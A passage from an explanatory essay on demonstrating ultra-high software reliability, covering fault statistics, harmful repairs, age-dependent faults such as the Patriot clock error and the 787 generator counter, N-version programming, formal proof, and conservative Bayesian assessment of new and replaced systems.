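| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The last column follows from the first two, because each class causes failures in proportion to its number of faults divided by the running time per failure. The two classes whose faults cause failures most often contain 1.4 percent of the faults and cause more than half the failures. The products were very similar, and the class whose faults cause failures least often made up between 31 and 34 percent of the faults in each.

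According to Cobb and Mills's table, the rarest third of faults causes less than 1 percent of failures. Ladkin notes that a third of the reports concerned faults too rare for testing to find, and infers that testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures. He appears to mistake the share of faults for the share of failures.

This helps testers of an ordinary product, because tests drawn from realistic use find the frequent faults first. Cobb and Mills use the figures to argue that testers should use such tests rather than try to exercise every path through the code. They calculate that realistic tests raise the mean time to failure 21 times as effectively.

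The same table is discouraging for anyone who needs ultra-high reliability. Suppose a product has 1,000 faults in these proportions, and engineers remove all but the 334 in the rarest class. Together, the remaining faults would still make each machine fail about once every 15 years, or 130,000 hours. Even a single 5,000-year fault has a failure rate of 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 23 times the airliner limit. *Modeling the Incidence of Postrelease Errors in Software* likewise finds that errors with a low individual probability often add up to a significant failure rate.

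### When a repair does more harm than good

IBM's customers had to decide whether to install fixes for faults that had not yet caused them problems. Adams pointed out that a fix can itself contain a design error. He found that most of the benefit came from removing a small number of frequent faults early in a product's life. Once the code had been in use for hundreds of months, a typical customer was better off not fixing most newly discovered faults until they caused a problem.

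A rough calculation shows where the balance tips. Suppose that a repair removes a fault with failure rate r, but has a probability b of introducing a new one, whose average failure rate is s. The repair lowers the expected failure rate only if

r > bs.

Jones reports in *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods* that, on average, 7 percent of repairs in the United States introduce a defect. The average fault in Adams's data causes a failure about once in 118 years. If new faults resemble the old ones, an average repair adds 7 percent of that rate, or one failure in about 1,700 years.

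On these assumptions, repairing a 5,000-year fault adds about three times as many failures as it prevents, and repairing a 1,580-year fault makes almost no difference. The exact threshold isn't very reliable, because Jones's figure is a broad average over many kinds of software and careful review may bring it much lower. Halving b to 3.5 percent would move the threshold to about 3,400 years, but the rarest third of the faults would still be better left unrepaired. The calculation also treats all failures as equally bad, so it doesn't apply to a rare fault that could kill somebody.

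Cobb and Mills make the much stronger claim that Adams traced most failures to an earlier attempt to fix something else. The claim suited the method they were promoting, in which engineers check code by logical argument instead of debugging it. In his own summary, Adams mentions only that fixes can cause additional problems.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, most reliability growth models assume that every repair succeeds, or that setbacks average out over time. A modeller can easily allow for a repair that changes nothing, but allowing for one that introduces a new fault is much harder. Dunham and Pierce also found that faults in their radar programs interacted with one another, which they suggest may explain why software sometimes becomes less reliable. For example, if one fault stops a calculation before it reaches another, correctly repairing the first will expose the second.

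### Faults that need a long run

Some service records are long enough to look like evidence of ultra-high reliability. Cobb and Mills report that the software in IBM's Wheelwriter typewriter had been in use for more than six years, with millions of users, and that nobody had reported a failure. If a million typewriters each ran for 200 hours a year, they would have run for 1.2 billion hours in six years. The formula for failure-free tests would then support an upper limit on the failure rate of one failure in 400 million hours.

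This has two problems. A typist who sees a wrong letter on the page will probably blame a finger and retype it, so failures can go unreported. Typists also switch their machines off at the end of the day, so a billion hours of typing may not include a single week-long run, and some faults appear only after a machine has run for longer than that.

A Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had such a fault. On 25 February 1991 it failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, explained the cause in its 1992 report *Patriot Missile Defense*. The battery's computer counted tenths of a second from startup. It converted this count into seconds to work out where to look for an approaching missile, using a 24-bit binary number for one tenth. One tenth has no exact binary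 form, so the result was too small by about one part in a million.

The timing error hardly matters after an hour, but after 100 hours it is about a third of a second, and a Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours and was searching in the wrong place. The Army had expected Patriot batteries to move often and run for only a few hours at each site. Data from Israel had already shown a loss of accuracy after eight hours, and the Army had written a correction, but it reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

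A fault in the Boeing 787 took much longer to appear. Each main generator has a control unit with a software counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power. The counter is probably a 32-bit count of hundredths of a second, which would overflow after 2³¹ hundredths, or 248.55 days. When it overflows, the unit enters a fail-safe mode and stops supplying electricity. If all the main units had started at the same time, the aircraft would lose all its AC power, possibly in flight. In 2015 the FAA issued an airworthiness directive that required operators to switch off the aircraft's electrical power at regular intervals.

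### Why more copies don't help

Suppose that a manufacturer tests 1,000 such control units for a day each, for a total of 24,000 hours. That is about four times as long as one unit needs to reach the overflow, but no unit runs for more than a day. If none fails, the usual formula supports a limit of one failure in 8,000 hours, even though any unit that stays on will fail after 5,965 hours. Testing a million units for a day would lower the limit to one failure in eight million hours but still wouldn't reveal the fault.

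The formula goes wrong because it assumes a constant failure rate. Let h(a) be the failure rate of a copy that has been running for a hours since its last restart. If n copies each run for A hours, the probability that none of them fails is

exp(−n ∫₀ᴬ h(a) da).

The integral stops at A, so what happens to older copies doesn't affect the test. Increasing n therefore improves the evidence only about runs no longer than A. If the manufacturer ran all 1,000 units for 247 days, it would have 5.9 million hours without a failure. That would be enough to claim one failure in about two million hours, even though every unit would fail within the next two days.

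The simplest remedy is to keep a few copies running for longer than any copy will run in service. This catches an overflowing counter even if nobody suspects one. It will usually also catch a memory leak, in which a program keeps claiming memory and never releases it. But the developers must leave the software alone while they wait for the result. If a firm restarts every copy for a monthly update, neither the firm nor its customers will see a fault that takes more than 31 days to appear until the updates stop.

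Operators can also restart a system in service often enough that it never runs longer than it did in tests. The FAA's directive took this approach for the 787, since a unit that restarts often enough never reaches the overflow. But log files, databases and saved settings usually survive a restart and can keep growing for years.

Testers who cannot wait for a system to age can make a new copy resemble an old one by setting its clock forward, loading its counters with large values or filling its storage with years of records. Starting a Patriot computer with its count at 100 hours would have produced the timing error at once, though testers would have had to compare its results with an accurate clock to see it. Starting a 787 control unit just below the overflow would have revealed that fault in seconds. However, testers must know which parts of the system change with age. Setting the clock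 forward does not reproduce a memory leak, because the leak depends on how much work the program has done.

A fault that appears only occasionally, and only in old units, is even harder to test for. To show with 95 percent confidence that units between 200 and 300 days old fail less than once in a million hours, a tester needs three million hours of running in that age range without a failure. That takes 1,250 units running for the full 100 days, after each has already run for 200 days. The tester could avoid the 200-day wait by copying the complete state of one 200-day-old unit to the other 1,249. But the units would then all share one machine's history, and a fault that depends on a different history might never appear.

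## Evidence other than testing: redundancy, proof and prior belief

Engineers do not rely on testing alone. They also give aircraft spare hydraulic systems, check designs by calculation before anyone builds them, and put more trust in firms whose earlier products worked well. Similarly, in software, several teams can write their own versions of a program to back one another up, a mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, and an assessor can start from existing beliefs about the developers and their methods. Each method can support stronger claims than a test of feasible length, but only if an assumption that is hard to check is true.

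### Three programs and a vote

Spare hardware works because parts break separately. If two computers have their own housings and power supplies, a breakdown in one hardly raises the chance of a breakdown in the other. The chance of losing both in the same hour is close to the product of their individual chances of failing in that hour, which are both small. A second copy of a program gives no protection against design faults, since it contains the same ones. In N-version programming, N teams therefore separately write programs to the same specification. A voter compares the outputs and passes on the majority answer.

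Butler and Finelli work out what this would achieve if the versions failed independently. Suppose there are three versions and each fails on one run in a million. The vote goes wrong only when at least two fail on the same run, which has probability

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹².

At one run per second, this gives 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or about one in 10,000 years, whereas a single version would fail about every twelve days. Testers could demonstrate each version's failure rate with three million failure-free runs, which would take only five weeks in real time. But if the versions don't fail independently, Butler and Finelli can say only that the system's chance of failing in an hour is between zero and about one in a hundred.

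In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs, and the average version failed on 0.07 percent of them. If failures were independent, two or more versions should have failed together on at most about 170 inputs. The actual number was substantially higher, and they rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level. According to Butler and Finelli, other researchers' experiments confirmed this result.

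The usual explanation for versions failing together is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in a hundred is hard, each version has a 7 percent chance of mishandling any given hard input, and every version handles the easy ones correctly. The average version then fails on 0.07 percent of inputs, as in the experiment. Two versions fail together on about one input in 20,000 (0.01 × 0.07²), a hundred times as often as independence predicts. This can happen even if the programmers didn't copy from each other, because when one version fails, the input must be hard, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

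In general, let θ be the chance that a newly written version fails on a particular input, and let p be the average of θ over all inputs. The chance that two versions both fail is the average of θ², so

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ).

The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Otherwise, versions written by teams that never speak to each other will still fail together with probability greater than p².

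Voting still helps. In the example, three versions and a vote would fail on about one input in 7,000, compared with one in 1,400 for a single version. That fivefold improvement may well be worth the cost of two more teams, but the improvement would have been almost 500-fold if the versions had failed independently.

Cost was long the main objection to N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again because language models now write programs cheaply. Lower cost doesn't make hard inputs easier to handle correctly, so the versions can still fail on the same ones. If the same model writes all the versions, they may share more mistakes than versions written by separate teams. An error in the specification will affect every version, whoever writes them.

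### Why nobody can test for independence

Some defenders of N-version programming replied that more disciplined development would make the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli show why nobody could confirm this for very reliable systems. A three-version system can fail whenever two versions fail together, so Butler and Finelli treat the probability of any such joint failure as a lower limit on the system's failure probability. For the system to fail less than once in a billion hours, every pair of versions must fail together less often than that. Showing this for even one pair takes as long a test as showing it for the whole system.

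A shorter test can mislead. Suppose that each version fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, the three-version system would fail about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour. Now suppose that they fail together once in ten million hours. A 100-year test would have a 92 percent chance of showing no joint failure. The testers might take this as evidence that the versions fail independently, although the system would fail more than 300 times as often as they had calculated.

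An experiment can count joint failures only if the versions fail together often enough to be observed. Knight and Leveson could therefore refute independence for their programs, but no experiment of that kind can establish or refute it for programs that fail together once in 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli also consider a general formula that would predict joint failures from measurable quantities. To validate it, researchers would have to test a sample of very reliable multi-version systems for more than 100,000 years each.

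Some very reliable versions may still fail independently. But multiplying their failure probabilities assumes that they do, and in the experiments that Butler and Finelli cite, this assumption was false wherever researchers could test it properly.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification uses proof instead of statistics. Engineers write a specification in a mathematical language, stating what the program must do for every allowed input, then use a theorem prover or similar tool to show that the program satisfies it. A successful proof covers every allowed input, including those that arrive once in 5,000 years, so it needs no operational profile. It can also cover a counter that overflows after 248 days, if the mathematical description includes the counter's size.

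A proof can establish what no feasible test can, but it can still be wrong or prove the wrong thing. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, lists the main ways this can happen. The proof tool may be unsound, meaning it sometimes accepts a false proof. The engineers may have misunderstood what the system was supposed to do. Their formal specification may be inconsistent, incomplete or wrong, and there may be gaps between the steps they verified.

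A correct proof is also about a mathematical model of the program, and that model has to match the machine that runs it. For example, someone could have proved in ordinary arithmetic that the Patriot battery's computer correctly converted its clock count into seconds. The proof would have been valid, but it would have missed the computer's rounding error. A self-modifying program that requires a proof before each change also depends on its model matching the machine.

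Nobody knows how often such problems occur. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that formal verification tools had improved and engineers had gained experience with them. Yet nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without such data, an assessor can only guess how much doubt should remain after a proof.

Even a small doubt about a proof matters when the target is the airliner limit of one failure in a billion hours. If the proof has one chance in a thousand of being wrong, and the program would then fail about once in 10,000 hours, the expected failure rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the limit.

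### A simple channel that may be perfect

A proof aims to show that a program has no faults, so it doesn't easily support a claim that the program fails at some small rate. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about both proof and good development practice, which they regard as evidence about the probability of perfection. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) defines a perfect program as one that will never fail in a specific operating environment. Zhao considers perfection possible for sufficiently simple software, but never certain.

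*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) suggests that experts would be more comfortable judging whether a program is perfect than whether it has a tiny failure rate. An expert might reasonably believe that the developers of a very simple program got it completely right. It's much harder to justify believing that a program too complex to be free of faults will still fail extremely rarely.

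Belief in perfection is especially useful over a long period, because a perfect program never fails, however long it runs. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* gives lifetime freedom from failure as one of the two main uses of such a belief. For the fleet of 1,000 airliners flying for 30 years, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives about a 90 percent chance that the failure never occurs. A 90 percent probability of perfection gives at least the same chance, without any claim about a failure rate. But it doesn't limit how often an imperfect program would fail, so the expected number of accidents could be far higher than with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

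The other main use is in systems with two channels, either of which can make the plant safe. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex channel A, which probably contains faults, beside a channel B that is simple enough to be possibly perfect. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect, so

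P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

The two probabilities can be multiplied because p_B is the probability that B contains a fault, whereas p_A is the probability that A fails on a demand. Whether B contains a fault was fixed when its developers finished it, so a hard demand arriving later cannot change that. Failures of the two channels may not be independent, since a demand that makes A fail may well be hard for B too. The formula also pessimistically assumes that if B contains a fault, it fails whenever A does.

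Suppose both figures are one in a thousand, so their product is one in a million. About 4,600 failure-free demands would support the figure for A at 99 percent confidence, but testing the product directly would take about 4.6 million.

There are three difficulties. An assessor knows neither p_A nor p_B for certain, and the same thing may make both of them worse than expected. For example, if engineers misunderstood what the plant needs, both channels may do the wrong thing. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how to allow for this by adding a probability C that some common cause defeats both channels:

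P(system fails) ≈ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

With C at 10⁻⁵ and the figure for each channel at 10⁻³, the total is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, nearly all of it from C. Making both channels ten times more reliable would reduce the total by less than a tenth. The chapter takes its value of C from the British nuclear industry, where nobody may claim a probability below 10⁻⁵ per operating hour for common-cause faults. It uses the same number per demand.

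The source of a figure of one in a thousand for p_B is also unclear. Zhao distinguishes between the share of similar programs that are perfect and an assessor's confidence that one particular program is perfect. To estimate the share directly, and be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in a thousand is imperfect, an assessor would need records of about 3,000 similar programs, none with a fault. Without such records, the figure is mostly an expert's judgement, though a much less extreme one than one in a billion.

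Finally, the system must have a safe state, such as shutdown for a reactor, and a reliable way to notice when A has failed. An airliner at cruising altitude can't shut down, so the argument suits protection systems much better than flight controllers.

### Starting from the least favourable belief

According to Bishop and colleagues, part of the reasoning behind the weaker claim at Sizewell B seems to have been that the experts were reasonably confident the software's probability of failure on demand (pfd) was below 10⁻⁴. The experts therefore thought it safe to treat 10⁻³ as the true figure when analysing the whole plant.

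Bishop and colleagues examined when such reasoning is sound. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor needs to state only one belief, which is that the probability of failure on demand is no more than y, with confidence 1 − x. Many prior beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the highest probability of failure on the next demand.

Before any testing, this worst case puts all the confidence exactly at y and all the doubt on a system that fails every time. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

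(1 − x)y + x.

If y is 10⁻⁴, the assessor must be 99.91 percent confident at the start to keep this at or below 10⁻³. An assessor who is only "reasonably confident" in 10⁻⁴ therefore cannot treat 10⁻³ as true.

Testing quickly improves matters, because a system that always fails cannot pass even one test. After n demands without a failure, the worst prior belief still has only two points. One is y and the other is some higher value z. The probability of failure on the next demand is

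[(1 − x)y(1 − y)ⁿ + xz(1 − z)ⁿ] / [(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ + x(1 − z)ⁿ],

with z chosen to make the result as large as possible. When n is well below 1/y, the worst z is close to 1/n. A system much worse than that would probably have failed the test, and one much better would add little risk.

Bishop and colleagues describe an assessor who is 99 percent confident that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no more than 0.0005. Before testing, the highest probability of failure consistent with this belief is 0.010495. After only 50 demands without a failure, it drops to 0.000573. More testing can never bring it below 0.0005, because the worst case assumes that if the assessor is right, the pfd is exactly 0.0005.

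By the same arithmetic, claims of ultra-high reliability seem to need surprisingly little testing. If an assessor is 99 percent confident that a system's pfd is below 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 7.4 million failure-free demands are enough to put the probability that it fails on the next demand at one in a billion. Starting from equal weight on every possible pfd, as Littlewood and Strigini did for somebody who knows nothing, would take about a billion failure-free demands. The difference is due entirely to the assessor's initial 99 percent confidence, which did not come from testing.

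A belief that the system may be perfect can replace that extreme initial claim. Bishop and colleagues extend their formula to include a probability that the pfd is exactly zero. Enough tests can then bring the worst-case result as low as the assessor likes. The table applies their formula to an assessor who believes the system may be perfect but has no opinion about how badly it would otherwise behave.

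| Initial belief in perfection | Failure-free demands needed for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on the next demand |
|---|---|
| 50% | 280 million |
| 90% | 39 million |
| 99% | 3.7 million |
| 99.9% | 370,000 |

If each demand takes a tenth of a second to test, 39 million demands would take about 45 days on one computer. This is probably the best case for combining tests with other evidence. It applies to software simple enough that a 90 percent belief in its perfection is reasonable, and the tests must meet all the usual conditions. The result covers only the next demand. Bishop and colleagues warn against using it to calculate the chance of surviving many demands, because the worst-case prior belief is then different.

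Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work out the worst case for that longer-term question. In their solution, an assessor can assign probabilities to any number of ranges of pfd, and the tests can include failures.

One comparison in the paper shows how much a complete prior belief reduces the testing required. An assessor who gives equal weight to every pfd needs 4,602 demands without failure to be 99 percent sure that the system will handle the next 46. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that those weights give to three ranges (below 10⁻⁶, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴) and uses the least favourable belief that fits them, the requirement rises to 46,861 demands. The assessor therefore needs about ten times as many tests to avoid assuming the shape of the belief within each range.

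After a system fails during the test and engineers repair it, the assessor can restart the count, or keep the failure and the earlier successes in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. Salako and Muhammad cite an earlier result by Littlewood and Wright that the second option is stricter. With equal weights, it requires 9,229 demands in total, slightly more than two complete tests of 4,602. It is cautious only if the repair did no harm. An assessor who fears that the repair made the system worse needs a belief about how the old and new versions are related.

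Salako and Muhammad write that the assessor's initial beliefs will strongly influence the result when assessing ultra-high reliability. Conservative methods at least show how strong those beliefs must be.

### When a perfect record reduces confidence

All these calculations assume that the outcome of one test has no effect on the chance of passing the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine what happens when an assessor is not quite sure of this. They describe the tests with two numbers: x, the pfd, and λ, the chance that a failure on one demand is followed by a failure on the next. The probability of passing n tests in a row is

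(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

When λ equals x, the tests are independent and the formula becomes (1 − x)ⁿ. When λ is 1, the system either passes every test or fails every test, so the probability of passing them all is 1 − x, however many there are. It is as if the system always failed in one laboratory out of 10,000 because of conditions there. The testers would almost certainly be working in a different laboratory, and they would learn nothing about the failures by running more tests in their own.

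Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who gives a 5 percent probability to this kind of positive correlation and another 5 percent to negative correlation, in which failures tend to be spread out. As the system passes more tests, the assessor's worst-case confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴ rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. The doubt about positive correlation causes the fall, while the doubt about negative correlation makes almost no difference.

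This happens because a very long run of successes is unlikely even for a good system if the tests are independent. A system with a pfd of 10⁻⁵ then has only about one chance in 22,000 of passing a million tests. A system with a pfd just above 10⁻⁴ and perfectly correlated tests has a 99.99 percent chance of passing them all. A million successes therefore favour the worse system over the better one by about 22,000 to one.

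A prior belief that the system may be perfect keeps confidence from collapsing, since a perfect system would also pass every test. This is the main result for protection systems in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022). With a 70 percent belief in perfection and a 5 percent doubt about positive correlation, the paper's formula gives a worst-case confidence that approaches 93 percent as successful tests accumulate. It never reaches certainty because no number of successes can distinguish a perfect system from one whose tests are perfectly correlated.

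For software that nobody expects to be perfect, such as a driverless car's, a few failures can give more confidence than none. Isolated failures are evidence that the tests don't all succeed or fail together, so the assessor can learn more from the successes. However, each additional failure greatly increases the amount of testing required.

The fall in confidence towards zero depends on taking the least favourable belief at every stage, so stopping a test early to preserve confidence would be silly. Salako and Zhao suggest that an imperfect system might have a perfect record because the tests are unusually easy or the oracle is missing failures. Once a system has passed far more tests than its developers expected, they would probably learn more by checking those possibilities than by running another million similar tests.

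### The dispute over putting a number on software

Littlewood and Strigini objected that aviation relies on a careful development process for software instead of a failure probability. They paraphrased the position of DO-178B, a guidance document for aircraft software, as being that the software needs a very low failure probability, but nobody can demonstrate one, so some other method will be used even though it is insufficient. Some people called this paraphrase a caricature.

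Ashmore, of the British Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, grants in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that the large amount of safety-critical software already in use shows that the process-based approach works. Engineers who reject probabilities for design faults can add that a number based mainly on expert judgement may look more scientific than it is. The table of beliefs in perfection shows that an assessor who raises an initial belief from 90 to 99 percent reduces the required testing by a factor of ten without learning anything new about the software.

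Littlewood and Strigini reply that this disagreement is about probabilities. Engineers who want better development practices must have some reason to expect those practices to reduce accidents. Yet Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence about how well the recommended practices work. They were astonished that users of the industrial standard IEC 61508 still disagreed about what developers could claim for a system after following the standard's recommended practices.

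Leaving out the software's failure rate can also lead engineers to improve the wrong part. Ashmore describes a system that fails if component C fails, or if software A and its mechanical backup B both fail. B has a failure rate of 10⁻² and C has a rate of 10⁻⁵. Engineers commonly give the software an implausibly low rate, such as 10⁻³¹. C then appears to cause almost all the risk, so they will try to improve C. But if they can justify only 10⁻² for the software, A and B fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times that of C. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is enough to change the decision here.

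Ashmore doesn't claim that engineers can quantify every program, and therefore expects that standards won't require it. He considers the millions of hours of testing barely plausible for real-time software. Butler and Finelli conclude, more harshly, that either regulators must relax the requirements to levels that tests can demonstrate, or everyone must give up demonstrating them by experiment, and they find neither option very appealing.

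The British nuclear industry has used both redundancy and independent checks on software. Salako and Zhao give the target probability of failure on demand for the hard-wired backup at Sizewell B as 10⁻⁴. The software's target is 10⁻³, and multiplying the two gives the 10⁻⁷ required of the whole protection system. Each target is modest enough for engineers to collect serious evidence about it, but multiplying them assumes that the software and the backup rarely fail on the same demand. British safety principles require checks on how the developers worked, and they also require a separate team to check the finished software and the test programme.

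Safety law in Britain already required risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. Members of a government study group chaired by one of Bishop's co-authors suggested a similar rule for evidence, under which assessors should be as confident as reasonably practicable that a system had reached its target. Bishop and colleagues reported in 2011 that nobody had taken up the suggestion that this confidence be formally demonstrated.

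If assessors apply a common-cause limit of 10⁻⁵ to the protection system of the proposed UK EPR, no pair of channels can meet the required pfd of 10⁻⁹, however good each channel is. Littlewood and Strigini suggest setting a less strict requirement for some systems, at least when they first enter service. The public would then have to decide openly whether to accept the risk while such a system built up an operating record.

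## What the old version's record says about the new one

An operating record takes years to build, and engineers seldom leave a system unchanged for that long. They repair faults, add functions and replace parts that suppliers have stopped making. With each change, somebody has to decide how much of the old version's record still applies to the new one.

The case for starting again is that a bad fix can do unlimited harm, which the old record can't rule out. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to become confident that a fix introduced no new fault is to run the program for a long time afterwards without seeing a failure caused by the fix. But once people have good reason to trust the fix, they say, the earlier evidence again supports confidence in the whole program.

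### Improving a trusted design in small steps

Engineers in older fields often build trust in a design by changing it a little at a time. As Littlewood and Strigini explain, designers find the part that most often causes the product to fail and replace it with one that performs better in ordinary tests. If the product's reliability depends in a simple, known way on the reliability of its parts, the product must now be more reliable too. It then stays in service long enough to build a convincing record before the designers move on to the next part. A long series of such steps could turn a product of ordinary reliability into one of ultra-high reliability, with good evidence at every stage.

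The later steps would be very slow. To show with 95 percent confidence that a version fails less than once in ten million hours, it must run for thirty million hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 airliners flying nine hours a day would take about nine years to fly that many hours.

The argument also fails if the parts interact in ways the designers don't understand. Reinforcing one part of a mechanical structure can shift the strain to another part that wasn't designed to carry it. Littlewood and Strigini think this problem is worse in software. They cite Adams's work on IBM's products as evidence that the reliability of some large systems levels off after a long history of fixes, at which point the next fix is as likely to do harm as good.

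In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) produced an interaction of this kind in a simulated car. A neural network drove the car, while a separate safety monitor used its own laser sensor to detect obstacles and braked in an emergency. They saved the network at several stages of training and ran each version on the same trips, then replayed the trips with the monitor switched on to see how many crashes it would have prevented. Further training could make the monitor less effective. In some cases it made the network safer on its own but the car as a whole, including the monitor, less safe.

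This can happen because a monitor handles some hazards better than others, and training may remove mainly the ones it would have handled. Suppose the network causes a hazard every 1,000 kilometres and the monitor handles 99 percent of them, so the car crashes once every 100,000 kilometres. Training then reduces the hazards to one every 5,000 kilometres, but the monitor can handle only 90 percent of those that remain, so the car now crashes once every 50,000 kilometres. The simulation was primitive and can't show how often this happens in real vehicles, but it shows that improving one component can make the whole system less safe.

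Littlewood and Strigini accept stepwise improvement only if designers keep the interactions between parts simple and well understood. They recommend running different functions on separate hardware, preventing programs from writing to each other's memory, and making safety monitors as independent as possible of the main controller. These precautions help but are not always enough. In the simulation, training the network changed how well the monitor worked, even though the monitor was a separate unit with its own sensor.

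An assessor who wants to carry evidence over from an old product to a new one also has to judge how similar they are. Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure this for software. They ask, for example, whether building a system that lands an aircraft automatically is similar to building one that carries out the pilot's commands electronically, and if so, how similar.

### The cost of a small doubt

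Regulators often make a simpler comparison by asking that the new system be no worse than the old one. The FDA, the American medical regulator, has a simplified approval process for devices "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before.

Even this comparison can be ambiguous. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a new alarm that warns operators of danger. If it misses fewer emergencies but raises more false alarms, its effect on safety depends on how the operators react.

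A clear comparison between the old and new systems can be put into numbers. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers an old system A and a new system B that does the same job in the same environment, such as the replacement for a reactor's shutdown system. Each has an unknown probability of failure on demand (pfd). The assessor knows a good deal about A, but all they have for B is a confidence c that its pfd is no higher than A's. This is the confidence in improvement, although it includes the possibility that B is only as good as A.

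Take the simplest case, in which the assessor knows that A's pfd is exactly p_A. With probability c, B's pfd is at most p_A. With probability 1 − c it is higher, and the assessor has said nothing about how much higher, so in the worst case B fails on every demand. The probability that B fails on its first demand is therefore at most

c × p_A + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p_A)c.

If p_A is 0.001 and c is 0.9, this comes to 0.1009. Doubt about the change contributes 0.1, and A's failures contribute only 0.0009. If A had been a thousand times more reliable, the worst case would still be just above 0.1. The assessor can lower it substantially only by becoming more confident in the change or by finding a reason why B can't be so bad.

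A real assessor is also unsure about A. Suppose that the assessor is 99 percent confident that A's pfd is no more than 0.001, which leaves a doubt α of 0.01. In the worst case, this doubt and the doubt about the change never coincide. There is then a 1 percent chance that A is terrible and B is equally terrible, and a separate 10 percent chance that A is good but B is terrible. That leaves 89 percent for the case in which B's pfd is at most 0.001. The worst case becomes

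1 − (c − α)(1 − p_A) = 1 − 0.89 × 0.999 ≈ 0.11.

If α is as large as c, the worst case is 1, so B may fail every time. An assessor who wants to use A's record therefore needs strong confidence both in A and in the change.

### What testing the new version adds

An 11 percent chance of failure seems implausibly high for a professionally built shutdown system. Even one test without a failure lowers the worst case to about 3 percent.

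Littlewood and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate the worst case after more tests. The calculation is the same as for a single system with 89 percent confidence in a pfd of 0.001, so A's record affects the result only by supporting that confidence. The table shows the highest probability of failure on the next demand, with 1 percent doubt about A throughout.

| Failure-free tests of B | c = 0.9 | c = 0.99 | c = 0.9, and A has a 50% chance of being perfect |
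|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.021 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0017 | 0.0047 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 | 0.00036 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000037 |

When c is 0.9, ten tests reduce the worst case about twentyfold. After 1,000 tests it is almost down to 0.001, and the exact confidence in the change hardly matters. An assessor who gave the change only a 50 percent chance of being no worse would still get about 0.0013.

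If the requirement is only a pfd of 0.001, a thousand tests of the new version almost restore what the assessor could claim for the old one. But, as with a single system, more tests can never take the worst case below the limit the assessor started from, here 0.001. To claim a pfd of one in a billion for the new version this way, the assessor would first need a claim at least that strong for the old one, and few systems have a record long enough to support it.

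Some belief that A is perfect removes this floor, because if A never fails and B is no worse, B never fails either. Suppose the belief in A's perfection is 50 percent and c is 0.9. In the worst case, all of the 10 percent doubt about the change applies when A is perfect, which still leaves a 40 percent probability that both systems are perfect. As B passes more tests, this becomes more probable, and the worst-case failure probability falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tests. By the same formula, reaching one in a billion would take about 380 million failure-free tests.

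Believing that A may be perfect helps only if that belief is stronger than the doubt about the change. If the belief is 5 percent and the doubt is 10 percent, the change might have done harm in every case in which A is perfect, and the floor returns. The method therefore works best for a very simple system and a very safe change.

### Why A's figures are a risky starting point for B

An assessor with a long record of A may have a full probability distribution for A's pfd, instead of a single limit. Littlewood and colleagues prove that it is optimistic to use this distribution as the prior belief about B and then update it with B's test results, even if B is certainly no worse than A.

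An extreme example shows why. Suppose that A is equally likely to be perfect or to fail on every demand. An assessor who uses these probabilities for B and sees it pass ten tests will conclude that B is perfect, because a system that always fails would have failed the first test. But B might be perfect if A is perfect and fail on one demand in a hundred if A always fails. This B is never worse than A, but if it is imperfect, it still has a 90 percent chance of passing ten tests. After it passes them, there is still a 47 percent chance that it is imperfect.

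An improvement can turn a terrible system into a mediocre one, whose faults take much longer to find in testing. A's probabilities put too much weight on faults that B's tests would easily reveal, so the tests seem more reassuring than they are.

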